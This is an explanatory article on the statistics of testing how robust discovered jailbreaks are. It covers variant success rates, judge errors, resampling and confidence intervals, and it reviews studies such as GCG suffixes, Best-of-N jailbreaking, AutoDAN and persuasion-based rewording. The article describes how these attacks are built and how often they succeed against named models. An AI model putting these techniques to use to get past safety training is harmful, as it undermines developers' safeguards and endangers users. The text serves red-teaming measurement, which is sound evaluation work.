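# Sampling Paraphrases and Perturbations Around Discovered Jailbreaks

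## What it means to sample around a found attack

A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a language model do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as explain how to commit a crime. Researchers have published many since 2023, and most of that work ends with a prompt that succeeds. The next step is to sample around the *found attack*, a prompt that has already produced the unwanted behaviour at least once. A tester uses a random rule to make many altered copies of the prompt, sends them to the model and counts how often the behaviour returns.

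The count distinguishes between two situations that look the same to someone who has only the found attack. The model may misbehave on that exact string and almost nothing near it, in which case a user without the string is unlikely to trigger the failure. Or the string may belong to a large family of prompts with the same effect, in which case filtering out that string achieves very little. Estimating the probability of failure in ordinary use from the count takes a further step, because real users do not write their prompts by the tester's random rule.

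### Optimised suffixes and semantic jailbreaks

Much of the early evidence concerns the *optimised suffix*. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG), which leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a string of tokens, the word fragments that a model takes as input. An automated search picks the string that makes the reply most likely to begin affirmatively, and the result usually looks like gibberish. GCG elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna-7B, an open model of that year.

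A *semantic jailbreak* works through the prompt's meaning, as in role-play, personas with unusual permissions and hypothetical scenarios. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) require the prompt to be fluent, with a perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under a reference language model) in the range of ordinary writing, and to contain no short stretch of tokens whose removal would neutralise the attack. Optimised suffixes meet neither condition. Removing the suffix leaves only the bare request, and nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000 in a measurement that Pratap and colleagues cite. Because the definition concerns the text, a fluent prompt written by a program can also meet it, although Pratap and colleagues group automated rewriting methods with the suffixes.

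If an attack depends on its exact characters, changing a few of them should often break it. If it depends on its meaning, typing errors should have little effect, and it should still work after a faithful paraphrase.

### Judges and the different success rates

Counting failures requires a rule for what a failure is. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines this rule as a function called the *judge*, which takes a response and the original harmful request and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 otherwise. The judge can be a person, a program that searches for certain phrases, or another language model. The paper distinguishes the judge from an ideal criterion, such as an expert's ruling on whether the response broke the developer's policy. Testers want to draw conclusions about that criterion but usually have access only to the judge.

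The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the fraction of attacks that the judge marks as successful, but papers differ on what they count as one attack. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SMOOTHLLM*, count each pair of a harmful request and a suffix. Pratap and colleagues count each conversation. An ASR of 50% over request-suffix pairs means that half the pairs in a collection worked when tested. It doesn't measure how often any one pair would work over repeated tries, or whether that pair would still work after being altered.

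Those are separate quantities and need separate names. *Reliability* is the share of repeated responses to one unchanged found attack that show the failure. An altered copy is a *variant*, and the random rule that produces it, for example "replace 10% of the characters at random", is the *perturbation distribution*. The *variant success rate* is the probability that a variant from a stated perturbation distribution still elicits the failure. Write $D$ for the distribution, $v$ for a variant, $R$ for a response and $J$ for the judge. Then the variant success rate is

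$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim D}\,[\,p(v)\,], \qquad p(v) = \Pr[\,J(R) = 1 \mid v\,].$$

This expression has two sources of randomness. The outer average is over the random choice of variant. The inner probability accounts for the randomness of the output, since chat systems normally sample each token at random and the same prompt can yield a refusal one time and compliance the next. Found attacks often have low reliability, so the natural comparison for $\theta$ is the success rate of the original prompt, not 100%. If the original prompt works 40% of the time, a variant success rate of 38% is a loss of only two percentage points.

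Averaging over responses is also a choice. Some studies instead collect several responses to a prompt and judge only the best one, which Chouldechova and colleagues call Top-1 aggregation. If the judge also selects the best response, one success in the batch is enough. A variant that works 10% of the time then counts as a success with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%, in batches of ten.

### Why more variants usually help more than more responses

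Suppose the tester draws $N$ variants independently, collects $M$ responses to each, and records each verdict as $J_{ij}$. The estimate is the plain average, and its variance has two parts:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} J_{ij}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{NM}.$$

Here $\sigma_B^2 = \mathrm{Var}[p(v)]$ is the between-variant variance, which is large when some variants work far better than others. The within-variant variance, $\sigma_W^2 = \mathbb{E}[p(v)(1-p(v))]$, measures the scatter among responses to the same variant. Miller (2024) derives this expression for ordinary benchmarks in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, with test questions in place of variants. Wang (2025) calls the first variance data noise and the second prediction noise in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*.

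$N$ divides both terms, while $M$ divides only the within-variant term. If the total number of responses $NM$ is fixed, the within-variant term stays the same however the tester splits them, and only a larger $N$ shrinks the other term. On variance alone, the best design is therefore one response to each of as many variants as possible. Miller gives an example where the success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that $\sigma_B^2 = 1/12$ and $\sigma_W^2 = 1/6$. Going from one response per question to two cuts the variance by a third, going to four cuts it by half, and no number of responses per question can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions cuts the variance by half and takes only as many responses as adding a second response to each question.

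Suppose two attacks both have a variant success rate of 10%. Every variant of attack A works 10% of the time, while one in ten of attack B's variants always works and the rest never do. A tester who collects ten responses to each of 100 variants gets a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points for attack A and 3 points for attack B, because the nine extra responses per variant add no information for attack B. Treating all 1,000 responses as independent would give 0.95 points for both. Miller warns against this pooling and shows its effect on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage, where the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. The same problem arises when a tester samples variants of several found attacks. Ten variants of one suffix resemble one another more than variants of ten different suffixes do, so the tester has to treat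 each found attack as a cluster when calculating the error bar.

Sampling several responses per variant is the only way to tell attack A from attack B, because the two produce the same distribution of counts when each variant gets one response. It also takes less work than adding variants when a person has to write or check every paraphrase. It can also help when comparing two models on a fixed set of prompts. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on capability benchmarks, such as mathematics and coding, and found that response noise is typically larger than question noise once both models answer the same questions, since similar models tend to do well and badly on the same questions. The relative sizes of the two kinds of noise could be different for variants of a single jailbreak.

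Miller advises against removing the within-variant term by lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. In his example of true-or-false questions with one-token answers, temperature zero turns every probability above one half into one and every probability below it into zero, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. A variant that worked 40% of the time would appear harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a related effect on 100 harmful prompts. The average success rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, while the distribution of the per-prompt probabilities changed a great deal.

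### Intervals, and what zero failures can establish

With one response per variant, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution and the variance simplifies to $\theta(1-\theta)/N$. The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly near 0 or 1; after zero successes it has no width at all. For that reason Pratap and colleagues use the Wilson score interval, which for $k$ successes in $n$ trials has the two end points

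$$\frac{k + z^2/2 \;\pm\; z\sqrt{k(n-k)/n + z^2/4}}{n + z^2}, \qquad z = 1.96 \text{ for } 95\%.$$

If 30 of 300 variants succeed, the interval runs from 7.1% to 13.9%.

When no variant succeeds, a shortcut from medicine gives an upper limit on the success rate $\theta$. The probability that 300 independent variants all fail is $(1-\theta)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives $\theta = 0.99\%$, the one-sided upper 95% limit. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the limit for any large $n$ is about $3/n$, which is called the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. The two-sided 95% Wilson interval for no successes in 300 variants reaches 1.3%, so a report should state which limit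 it uses. A tester who wants 99% confidence replaces the 3 with 4.6.

The $n$ in the rule is the number of independent draws. Thirty variants with ten responses each also make 300 responses, but if each variant either always works or never does, the tester has made only 30 independent draws and the limit is near 10%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If 100 of the 300 variants are paraphrases, the limit for paraphrases alone is 3%.

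A few hundred samples are too few to estimate some current success rates reliably. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran automated attacks on three Claude models from Anthropic, using 7,826 harmful requests, and counted a success only when at least four of five judge models agreed. The table shows three of the rates. The last two columns are calculated with the binomial formula, assuming independent draws.

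| Attack and target | Successes / attempts | ASR per attempt | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing one success | Draws for a standard error of one fifth of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed obfuscation templates, Fable 5 | 17 / 46,956 | 0.04% | about 8,300 | about 69,000 |
| One-shot persuasion, Fable 5 | 33 / 7,826 | 0.42% | about 710 | about 5,900 |
| Tree search by an attacker model, Fable 5.1 | 685 / 7,826 | 8.75% | about 33 | about 260 |

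These ASRs are measured over many requests, not over variants of one prompt, so they are only a guide to magnitude here. The sample sizes are also minimums. The 46,956 attempts consist of six templates applied to the same 7,826 requests, so they are not independent. The measured rate also depends on how responses are judged. Franco reports a pooled rate of 5.76% for Opus 4.8 under the four-of-five rule; it would be 10.39% if one judge's vote sufficed and 1.37% if all five had to agree. At rates this low, a judge's errors can outnumber the real failures. If the true rate is 0.1% and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, the tester will observe a rate of about 1.1%, and nearly all of the flagged responses will be errors.

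### Three choices that fix the meaning of a result

Larger samples narrow the interval around $\theta$, but they don't make two values of $\theta$ comparable if testers defined them differently. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one. The definition of a variant success rate depends mainly on the perturbation distribution, the check that a variant still makes the same request, and the judge.

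A harmless sentence shows what the usual alterations look like.

| Alteration | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Please tell me how to bake a loaf of bread. |
| Character change: 10% of characters replaced at random positions | Pleaqe tell me hxw to bake a lo9f of brzad. |
| Character change: a block of 10% replaced | Please tell me how to r7#w a loaf of bread. |
| Paraphrase | What steps do I follow to bake a loaf of bread? |
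| Change of context | You are the assistant of a cookery school. Please tell me how to bake a loaf of bread. |

A tester can state the **perturbation distribution** exactly for character changes. Robey and colleagues define three rules, each with a percentage $q$. *Insert* adds a random character after each of $q$% of the characters, *swap* replaces $q$% of them at scattered positions, and *patch* replaces one consecutive block of that length. The tester also has to say which text the rule applies to, because "10% swap" is ambiguous otherwise. Robey and colleagues altered only the suffix when they showed how fragile optimised suffixes are, but the defence they built on that finding alters the whole prompt, including the request. Paraphrases have no such formula, and their distribution depends on the rewriting model, its instruction and its temperature. For changes of context, the tester has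 to list the system prompts, personas or earlier conversation used to produce the variants. The description should also include the target model's settings, such as its own system prompt and its limit on response length.

The **same-request check** identifies variants that no longer make the original request. In the table's example of a replaced block, the verb "bake" has disappeared, so a reply about slicing bread would show nothing about the model's willingness to explain baking. Similarly, a paraphrasing model may soften or drop a jailbreak's harmful request, and the target's harmless answer then looks like evidence that the attack is fragile. If 100 variants yield 20 successes but only 40 still make the original request, the success rate is 20% over all variants and 50% over the valid ones. The 20% rate is appropriate for studying the effect of unfiltered random noise, while the 50% rate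 helps assess whether the model's weakness extends to other wordings of the request.

Much early work used a simple **judge**. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), following Zou and colleagues, counts an attack as successful if the response contains none of about thirty phrases, among them "Sorry", "I cannot" and "illegal". With altered prompts, this rule can err in both directions. A model that receives scrambled text may reply with confused but harmless prose, which counts as a success because it contains no refusal phrase. A response that gives full instructions and mentions that they are illegal counts as a refusal. Zou and colleagues describe a similar problem in designing the attack itself, where a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke would produce an agreeable opening but no harmful content. A judge that compares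 the whole response with the original request avoids these particular mistakes, which matters more when measuring a success rate over altered prompts than when testing the found attack alone.

### The destruction rate in image classification

Computer-vision researchers made this kind of measurement years before anyone attacked a chatbot. An adversarial example is an image with small pixel changes that cause a classifier to mislabel it. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, asked whether such images still fool the classifier after someone prints them and photographs the print. They defined the *destruction rate* as the fraction of adversarial images that the classifier no longer mislabels after a transformation. The exact formula counts only images that the classifier labels correctly in clean form and wrongly in adversarial form:

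$$d = \frac{\text{number with clean right, adversarial wrong, transformed adversarial right}}{\text{number with clean right, adversarial wrong}}.$$

If $d$ is the destruction rate, $1-d$ corresponds to a variant success rate, except that it averages over many attacks, here with one photograph of each, rather than over many copies of one attack. Judging success is trivial here because every image in the dataset has a correct label. As an equivalent of the same-request check, Kurakin and colleagues also printed and photographed the clean images. In one condition, the classifier's accuracy on these fell from 85.3% to 79.8%, so printing and photographing caused some errors even without an attack.

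Destruction rates ranged from 12.5% for a one-step attack with large pixel changes to 90.3% for an iterative attack with finer ones, based on 102 randomly chosen images per condition and counting only the classifier's top label. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative methods rely on subtler pixel patterns, which the camera is more likely to destroy. The transformation mattered as much as the attack. Changing brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the adversarial images from the one-step method and the basic iterative method, while blur, noise and JPEG compression could destroy 80% to 90% of those from iterative methods. A follow-up, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), used the same measure and found that varying the distance between camera and object severely disrupted most attacks.

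Kurakin and colleagues repeated the test using only attacks that had fooled the classifier with at least 80% confidence before printing. For the one-step attack with the largest pixel changes, the destruction rate fell from 12.5% to 5.1%. For the iterative attack that aims at the least likely label, with pixel changes of the same size, the rate rose from 72.2% to 87.5%, so high-confidence attacks of this type survived the camera less often than the full set.

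## Sending a found attack again unchanged

In the image-classification tests, checking each adversarial image once before printing was enough, because a classifier normally gives the same image the same label. A chat model's replies vary, so the tester has to send the found attack many times unchanged before altering it. Otherwise, if few variants succeed, the tester can't tell whether the alterations broke the attack or it rarely worked in the first place.

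### The resampling test in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, ran this test on attacks from their own search. The search randomly varies a harmful request and sends it to a model, repeating until a judge flags the response or the search reaches its limit, which was 10,000 attempts per request for text. The 159 requests came from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful behaviours. Hughes and colleagues then sent the successful prompts back to the same model 100 times each, at temperature 1 and at temperature 0. The table shows the results for six commercial models from 2024.

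| Model | Requests broken by the search | Reliability at temperature 1 | Reliability at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92% | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 26.4% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 64% | 15.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 14.9% | 15.0% |

On every model, attacks resent unchanged at temperature 1 failed more often than they succeeded. Attacks delivered as images or audio were even less reliable, with an average reliability of 25% for images and 15% for audio.

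The paper gives conflicting averages for the text attacks. The figure is about 20% in the introduction and 30% in the results section, while the table caption gives 32% for temperature 1 and 47% for temperature 0. The unweighted means of the table's columns are 28.6% for temperature 1 and 32.8% for temperature 0. Weighting each model by the share of requests broken raises the temperature 1 mean to 30%, which may be the source of the figure in the results section, but raises the temperature 0 mean to only 34%. The per-model rates are safer to use. If the test covered one attack per broken request, there were about 79 attacks on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 124 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even if every attack either always worked or never did, the standard errors would be only 4 to 5 percentage points, far smaller than the gap between those two models.

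Lowering the temperature to 0 changed the average success rates by less than 8 points but changed their distribution much more. Attacks tended to work nearly every time or fail nearly every time, so an average of 51.7% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet means, roughly, that half the attacks almost always worked and the other half almost never did. This is the same rounding towards 0 and 1 as in Miller's true-or-false example. The rounding was incomplete because the models' outputs still varied slightly, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to floating-point differences and to providers running a model across many machines. A tester should use the same temperature for the unchanged attack and its variants, since temperature alone could otherwise explain a difference between them.

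The search succeeds partly because of chance in the model's response and partly because of the particular prompt. Hughes and colleagues conclude that it exploits randomness in the system and doesn't discover reliable harmful patterns, but their figures support only part of this. When they sent each request once in its plain wording, Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with one of 159 (0.6%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro with none. The found attacks on those models worked 46.0% and 14.9% of the time. Some of that gap arises because the search succeeds more often on easier requests, but altered prompts also did better on identical requests. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 500 randomly varied attempts succeeded on 24% of the requests, 3.5 times as many as 500 attempts with the plain wording. At temperature 0, repeating the plain wording gained almost nothing on most models, while the search with random variation remained effective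 on all of them.

Low reliability matters less to an attacker than to a tester. An attack that works 15% of the time has an 80% chance ($1 - 0.85^{10}$) of succeeding at least once in ten sends. For the tester, low reliability makes small effects hard to detect. Suppose an attack succeeds 15% of the time and its variants succeed 10% of the time. With 100 responses to the original and one response to each of 100 variants, the standard error of the difference is 4.7 points, about as large as the difference. It takes around 330 responses on each side for a 95% interval around that difference to exclude zero.

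### Why one success overstates reliability

Before the resampling test, each of these prompts had been tried once and had succeeded. Their success rate was expected to fall on resampling, because the search had selected them for that success. A simple model shows how large the drop can be.

Suppose the prompts that a search tries have different reliabilities, and that these follow a *Beta distribution*, a flexible family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two positive parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. The family is convenient because it is easy to update. After $k$ successes and $m$ failures on one prompt, the distribution for that prompt's reliability $r$ is Beta$(\alpha+k,\ \beta+m)$, so

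$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid k, m] = \frac{\alpha + k}{\alpha + \beta + k + m}.$$

If reliability across prompts follows a Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution, most prompts almost never work, a few work often, and the average reliability is 1%. After a prompt succeeds on its only attempt, its expected reliability is 1.1/11, or 10%. That is ten times the average for the prompts tried, because prompts that work often are overrepresented among the successes, but far below the 100% success rate observed in that one attempt.

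| Evidence on one prompt | Updated distribution | Expected reliability |
|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1% |
| 1 success in 1 send | Beta(1.1, 9.9) | 10% |
| 2 successes in 2 sends | Beta(2.1, 9.9) | 17.5% |
| 10 successes in 10 sends | Beta(10.1, 9.9) | 50.5% |
| 1 success in 100 sends | Beta(1.1, 108.9) | 1% |
| 1 success, then 30 in 100 resends | Beta(31.1, 79.9) | 28% |

Under this prior, 47% of prompts that have succeeded once would fail the next ten times they are sent. The expected success rate of such a prompt, sent unchanged, is only 10%. If a tester draws 100 variants of it and eight succeed, the alterations may have had almost no effect, though the tester might report that they destroyed the attack.

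The size of the effect depends on how much the prompts differ. If $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of reliability among the prompts tried, then for any distribution

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid \text{one success}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[r^2]}{\mathbb{E}[r]} = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}.$$

In the example, $\sigma^2$ is 0.0009, so the estimated reliability after one success is 0.01 + 0.09, or 10%. If every prompt had a reliability of exactly 1%, the variance would be zero and a success would leave the estimate at 1%. Under two other priors with the same 1% mean, one success raises the estimate to 2% for Beta(1, 99) and 50.5% for Beta(0.01, 0.99). A tester who doesn't know the spread can't use the formula to correct a single success and has to resend the prompt. After 100 resends, the choice between these priors matters much less. The count should exclude the response that led to the prompt's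 selection.

Another remedy is to accept an attack only after it succeeds more than once. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) proposes accepting a prompt only if the judge labels the response harmful in all $k$ trials. They tested this with four automated attacks, five open models and two judge models, on a small subset of a public benchmark. Requiring ten harmful verdicts for acceptance instead of one increased the share of prompts that later passed a ten-verdict test by 12 to 30 percentage points.

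A stricter entry test reduces the selection effect but doesn't remove it, as the 50.5% in the table shows. An all-or-nothing test also measures reliability poorly. An attack that works 90% of the time passes ten independent trials in a row with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, so it would usually count as a failure. The share of fresh responses in which the attack succeeds is a more accurate measure.

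### Predicting success over many attempts

The spread of success probabilities also determines how quickly an attacker makes progress by trying again. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a Beta distribution to predict the results of many attempts from a few. In this method, called SABER, each attempt samples a new prompt, response and verdict, and each success probability is for a harmful request rather than a particular attack. The same mathematics would apply to a collection of found attacks with different reliabilities.

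Let $p$ be the probability that one attempt on a given request succeeds, and let ASR@$N$ be the share of requests with at least one success in $N$ attempts. If attempts on a request are independent, all $N$ fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. Averaging this over a Beta distribution of $p$ gives the share of requests still unbroken:

$$1 - \mathrm{ASR@}N = \prod_{i=0}^{N-1} \frac{\beta+i}{\alpha+\beta+i} \approx C N^{-\alpha}, \qquad C = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}.$$

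Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. For large $N$, the unbroken share falls as a power of $N$, at a rate set by $\alpha$. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests have success probabilities close to zero, so they take many attempts to break.

Feng and colleagues fitted $\alpha = 0.37$ and $\beta = 2.14$ for random text variation against GPT-4.1-mini, using one of the two judges. These values give an average success probability of about 15% per attempt. The Beta model predicts that 20 attempts would break about 60% of requests, compared with 96% if every request had a 15% chance per attempt. Each further tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the unbroken share by $10^{-0.37}$, or 0.43. The formula gives an ASR of about 90% at 1,000 attempts, and the measured value was 92.6%.

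In practice SABER makes $n$ attempts on each request and chooses the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed numbers of successes most likely. The preferred version of the method then extrapolates from the ASR already measured at $n$ attempts:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR@}N} = 1 - (1 - \mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}.$$

The obvious alternative is to use each request's observed success rate as its true probability. This assigns zero probability to every request with no successes in the first $n$ attempts, so those requests stay unbroken in the forecast however large $N$ becomes.

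Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges, making 10,000 attempts on each of the 159 HarmBench requests for every combination. They drew 100 of the attempts at random and used them to predict ASR@1000. The errors in the paper's results table average 1.66 percentage points, although its introduction gives 1.25, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. The largest error was 6.05 points, where SABER predicted 82.5% and the measured rate was 88.6%.

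The tests also show that ranking attacks by single attempts can be misleading. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text variation did worse than a model trained to write adversarial suffixes on the first attempt, but better after 15 attempts.

Feng and colleagues also simulated different ways of dividing 10,000 attempts among requests. Making about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests gave the most precise estimate of $\alpha$. One attempt per request is best for estimating an average, but it would not work for $\alpha$, which depends on the spread of the probabilities as well as their mean.

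The Beta distribution is an assumption that doesn't always fit. It passed statistical checks in nine of the 12 combinations. Feng and colleagues found that the other three had borderline results or too many requests with success rates near 0 or 1. The basic model also gives every request a nonzero chance of success, which implies that every request breaks eventually. If a fixed filter blocks some requests every time, the ASR will level off at the share of requests that the filter doesn't cover. Feng and colleagues extend the model to this case, but 100 failures in a row could come from an unbreakable request or from one that breaks once in 10,000 attempts.

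The model also assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from each refusal or a provider who suspends an account after repeated attempts. SABER underestimated risk more often than it overestimated it. The experiments used a single benchmark and no costly frontier model, and the fitted parameters apply only to the set of requests, attack, target and judge used to fit them.

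### How judge errors accumulate

The measured rates that SABER predicted so closely came from automated judges. A good forecast in that test is a forecast of how many requests the judge will eventually mark as broken, and some of those marks may be mistakes. Repetition makes such mistakes more important. If a judge wrongly flags a harmless response with probability $f$, and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one false success among $N$ harmless responses is

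$$1 - (1-f)^N.$$

| False-positive rate $f$ | 1 response | 10 responses | 100 responses | 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

If its errors were independent, a judge with 99% accuracy on harmless responses would report at least one success on most requests after 100 tries, even if the model had refused every time. Errors are rarely fully independent, because a judge that misreads one kind of response will misread it repeatedly on some requests and never on others. The share of requests with a false success then rises more slowly, but it still rises with the number of tries.

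In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show how much the judge can matter in an experiment with no attack. They sent 50 harmful requests in their original wording to Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023. They sent each request 100 times at temperature 0.8, the default in a popular program for running open models. A request counted as broken if the evaluation found a success among its 100 responses.

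The resulting ASR over requests was 100% under keyword matching for refusal phrases, 80% under a fine-tuned classifier, and 50% under a language-model judge that scored whether the response refused and how specific and convincing it was. The keyword result means only that every request received at least one response without a listed phrase, and some of the responses were incoherent text containing words from the request. An informal manual check put the rate at about 42%, close to the model judge's 50%. Nguyen and colleagues describe that check as subjective, and they did not validate the model judge independently.

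In the same study, the ASR was 0% under all three judges when each of the 50 requests received a single response. By the rule of three, that result rules out only per-response success rates above about 6%. If every request had the same small probability of success, a rate of 0.7% per response would be enough to break half of them within 100 tries. Any found attack must therefore be compared with the plain request, using the same number of responses for each.

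Hughes and colleagues knew that repeated sampling would expose their judge's mistakes, so they discarded responses of 50 words or fewer and those that mostly restated the request, and reviewed by hand the outputs that the judge flagged. The review couldn't undo every error, because a false success ended the search on that request before the remaining attempts were used. This made the ASR for Claude 3 Opus appear to level off too early.

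*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how much such errors can distort a comparison. In one case, best-of-N sampling had the highest ASR of the attacks tested, but the lowest once ASR was corrected for the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

The resampling test is much less exposed to this problem, because reliability is a share of responses. If the true reliability is $r$ and the judge catches a fraction $t$ of real failures, the expected measured share is

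$$t\,r + f(1-r),$$

whatever the number of responses. With $r = 15\%$, $t = 95\%$ and $f = 1\%$, the measured reliability is 15.1%. Extra responses narrow the interval around this figure without pushing the figure itself upwards. They also help to identify prompts that entered the collection by a judge's error: such a prompt will usually return to a rate near $f$ when the tester sends it again.

A random judge adds another kind of noise. Monteuuis and colleagues found that the share of prompts counted as successful dropped by 12 to 24 points when they required ten harmful verdicts out of ten rather than one. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to 0, and they attribute it entirely to randomness in the judge. It is therefore not evidence that the attacks are unreliable. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 removes most of this noise, although a repeatable verdict can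 still be wrong. A tester can save the responses and have the judge score them twice to find out how much of a drop comes from the target model.

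## Paraphrasing optimised suffixes and fluent attacks

Small character changes stop most optimised suffixes. Pratap and colleagues cite figures in which editing 10% of the characters brings the ASR below 1%. Paraphrasing is a better test of whether an attack depends on its meaning. A second language model rewrites the whole prompt in different words, and the target receives only the rewritten version. Researchers first tried this in 2023 as a defence applied to every incoming prompt, but their results are also early samples of attack variants, usually with one paraphrase per attack.

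### Three early tests

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues added a 20-token GCG suffix to harmful requests. They optimised the suffix jointly on two open models, Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, and also tested it on a third, Alpaca-7B. GPT-3.5 then paraphrased each full prompt, including the suffix, at temperature 0.7. The attack success rate (ASR) in the table is the share of requests whose responses contained none of the listed refusal phrases.

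| Target model | Request with suffix | Same prompt after paraphrase | Plain request, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing returned the ASR to roughly the rate for the plain request. Guanaco complies with almost as many of these requests without an attack (last column), so its 33% ASR after paraphrasing does not mean the attack survives a third of the time. With 100 requests per condition, and treating the conditions as independent, the 95% interval for Guanaco's two-point difference runs from about −11 to +15 points.

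The paper says successful attacks on Vicuna fell from 74 to 5, which doesn't fit the 79% in its table. Since 74 and 5 add up to 79, paraphrasing probably stopped 74 of 79 successful attacks and left 5 working, which would be a destruction rate of 94%. No attack that had failed began to work after paraphrasing, although rewriting can make other jailbreaks more effective.

In *AutoDAN*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on GCG and their own fluent attack. AutoDAN starts from a handwritten jailbreak and varies its sentences and words, so the result still reads as prose. In an appendix, they applied both attacks to the same 100 requests, with Vicuna-7B as the target and GPT-3.5 as the paraphraser. Paraphrasing reduced GCG's ASR from 97% to 6% (95% Wilson interval 3% to 12%) and AutoDAN's from 97% to 68% (58% to 76%).

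This is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of attack, because the model, requests, paraphraser and starting rate are the same. Liu and colleagues also looked at the paraphrases and found that the paraphraser usually discards the GCG suffix, which looks like garbled text, whereas AutoDAN's prompts keep their meaning.

The judge in this comparison searched for refusal phrases, and the same paper shows how unreliable that can be. On 50 responses from Llama 2 to GCG attacks, the phrase search and a panel of five people each counted seven successes (14%), but they agreed on only 76% of the responses. They must therefore have shared just one success, and each counted six that the other did not. A fluent role-play prompt may also draw a harmless reply in character that contains no refusal phrase, so the 68% could be too high. Such errors would have to be very common to explain a gap of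 62 points.

In the third test, *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a model to reword harmful requests using 40 persuasion techniques, such as logical appeals and endorsements by an authority. They tested reworded versions of 50 requests in up to ten trials, with up to 40 techniques in each trial. A request counted as successfully jailbroken once a GPT-4 judge gave any response the highest harm score. They then tested defences against these prompts, including paraphrasing with ChatGPT and *retokenisation*, which breaks words into smaller pieces.

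| Target model | ASR over requests, no defence | After paraphrase | After retokenisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 92% | 34% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 | 94% | 58% | 62% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 60% | 76% |

Zeng and colleagues suggest that these defences protected the GPT models less well than Llama 2 because the GPT models understand altered text better. With 50 requests, each standard error is about 7 points, so the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 after paraphrasing is negligible. The gap between them and Llama 2 is larger than chance would readily explain.

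These figures are hard to convert into success rates for individual variants, because the table describes them as ten-trial results. If each request had ten paraphrased prompts, each with an independent success probability of only 9%, at least one would succeed on about 61% of requests. If each request had only the one prompt that had already worked, roughly two thirds of the successful prompts against GPT-4 still worked after being paraphrased.

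### Whether the paraphrase keeps the attack

The rate after paraphrasing combines two things: how often the paraphraser keeps the content that made the attack work, and how well that content works in its new form. Let $k$ be the probability that a paraphrase keeps the attack content, $s$ the success rate of those that keep it, and $b$ the success rate of those that contain only the plain request. Then the variant success rate is

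$$\theta = k\,s + (1-k)\,b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta - b = k\,(s-b).$$

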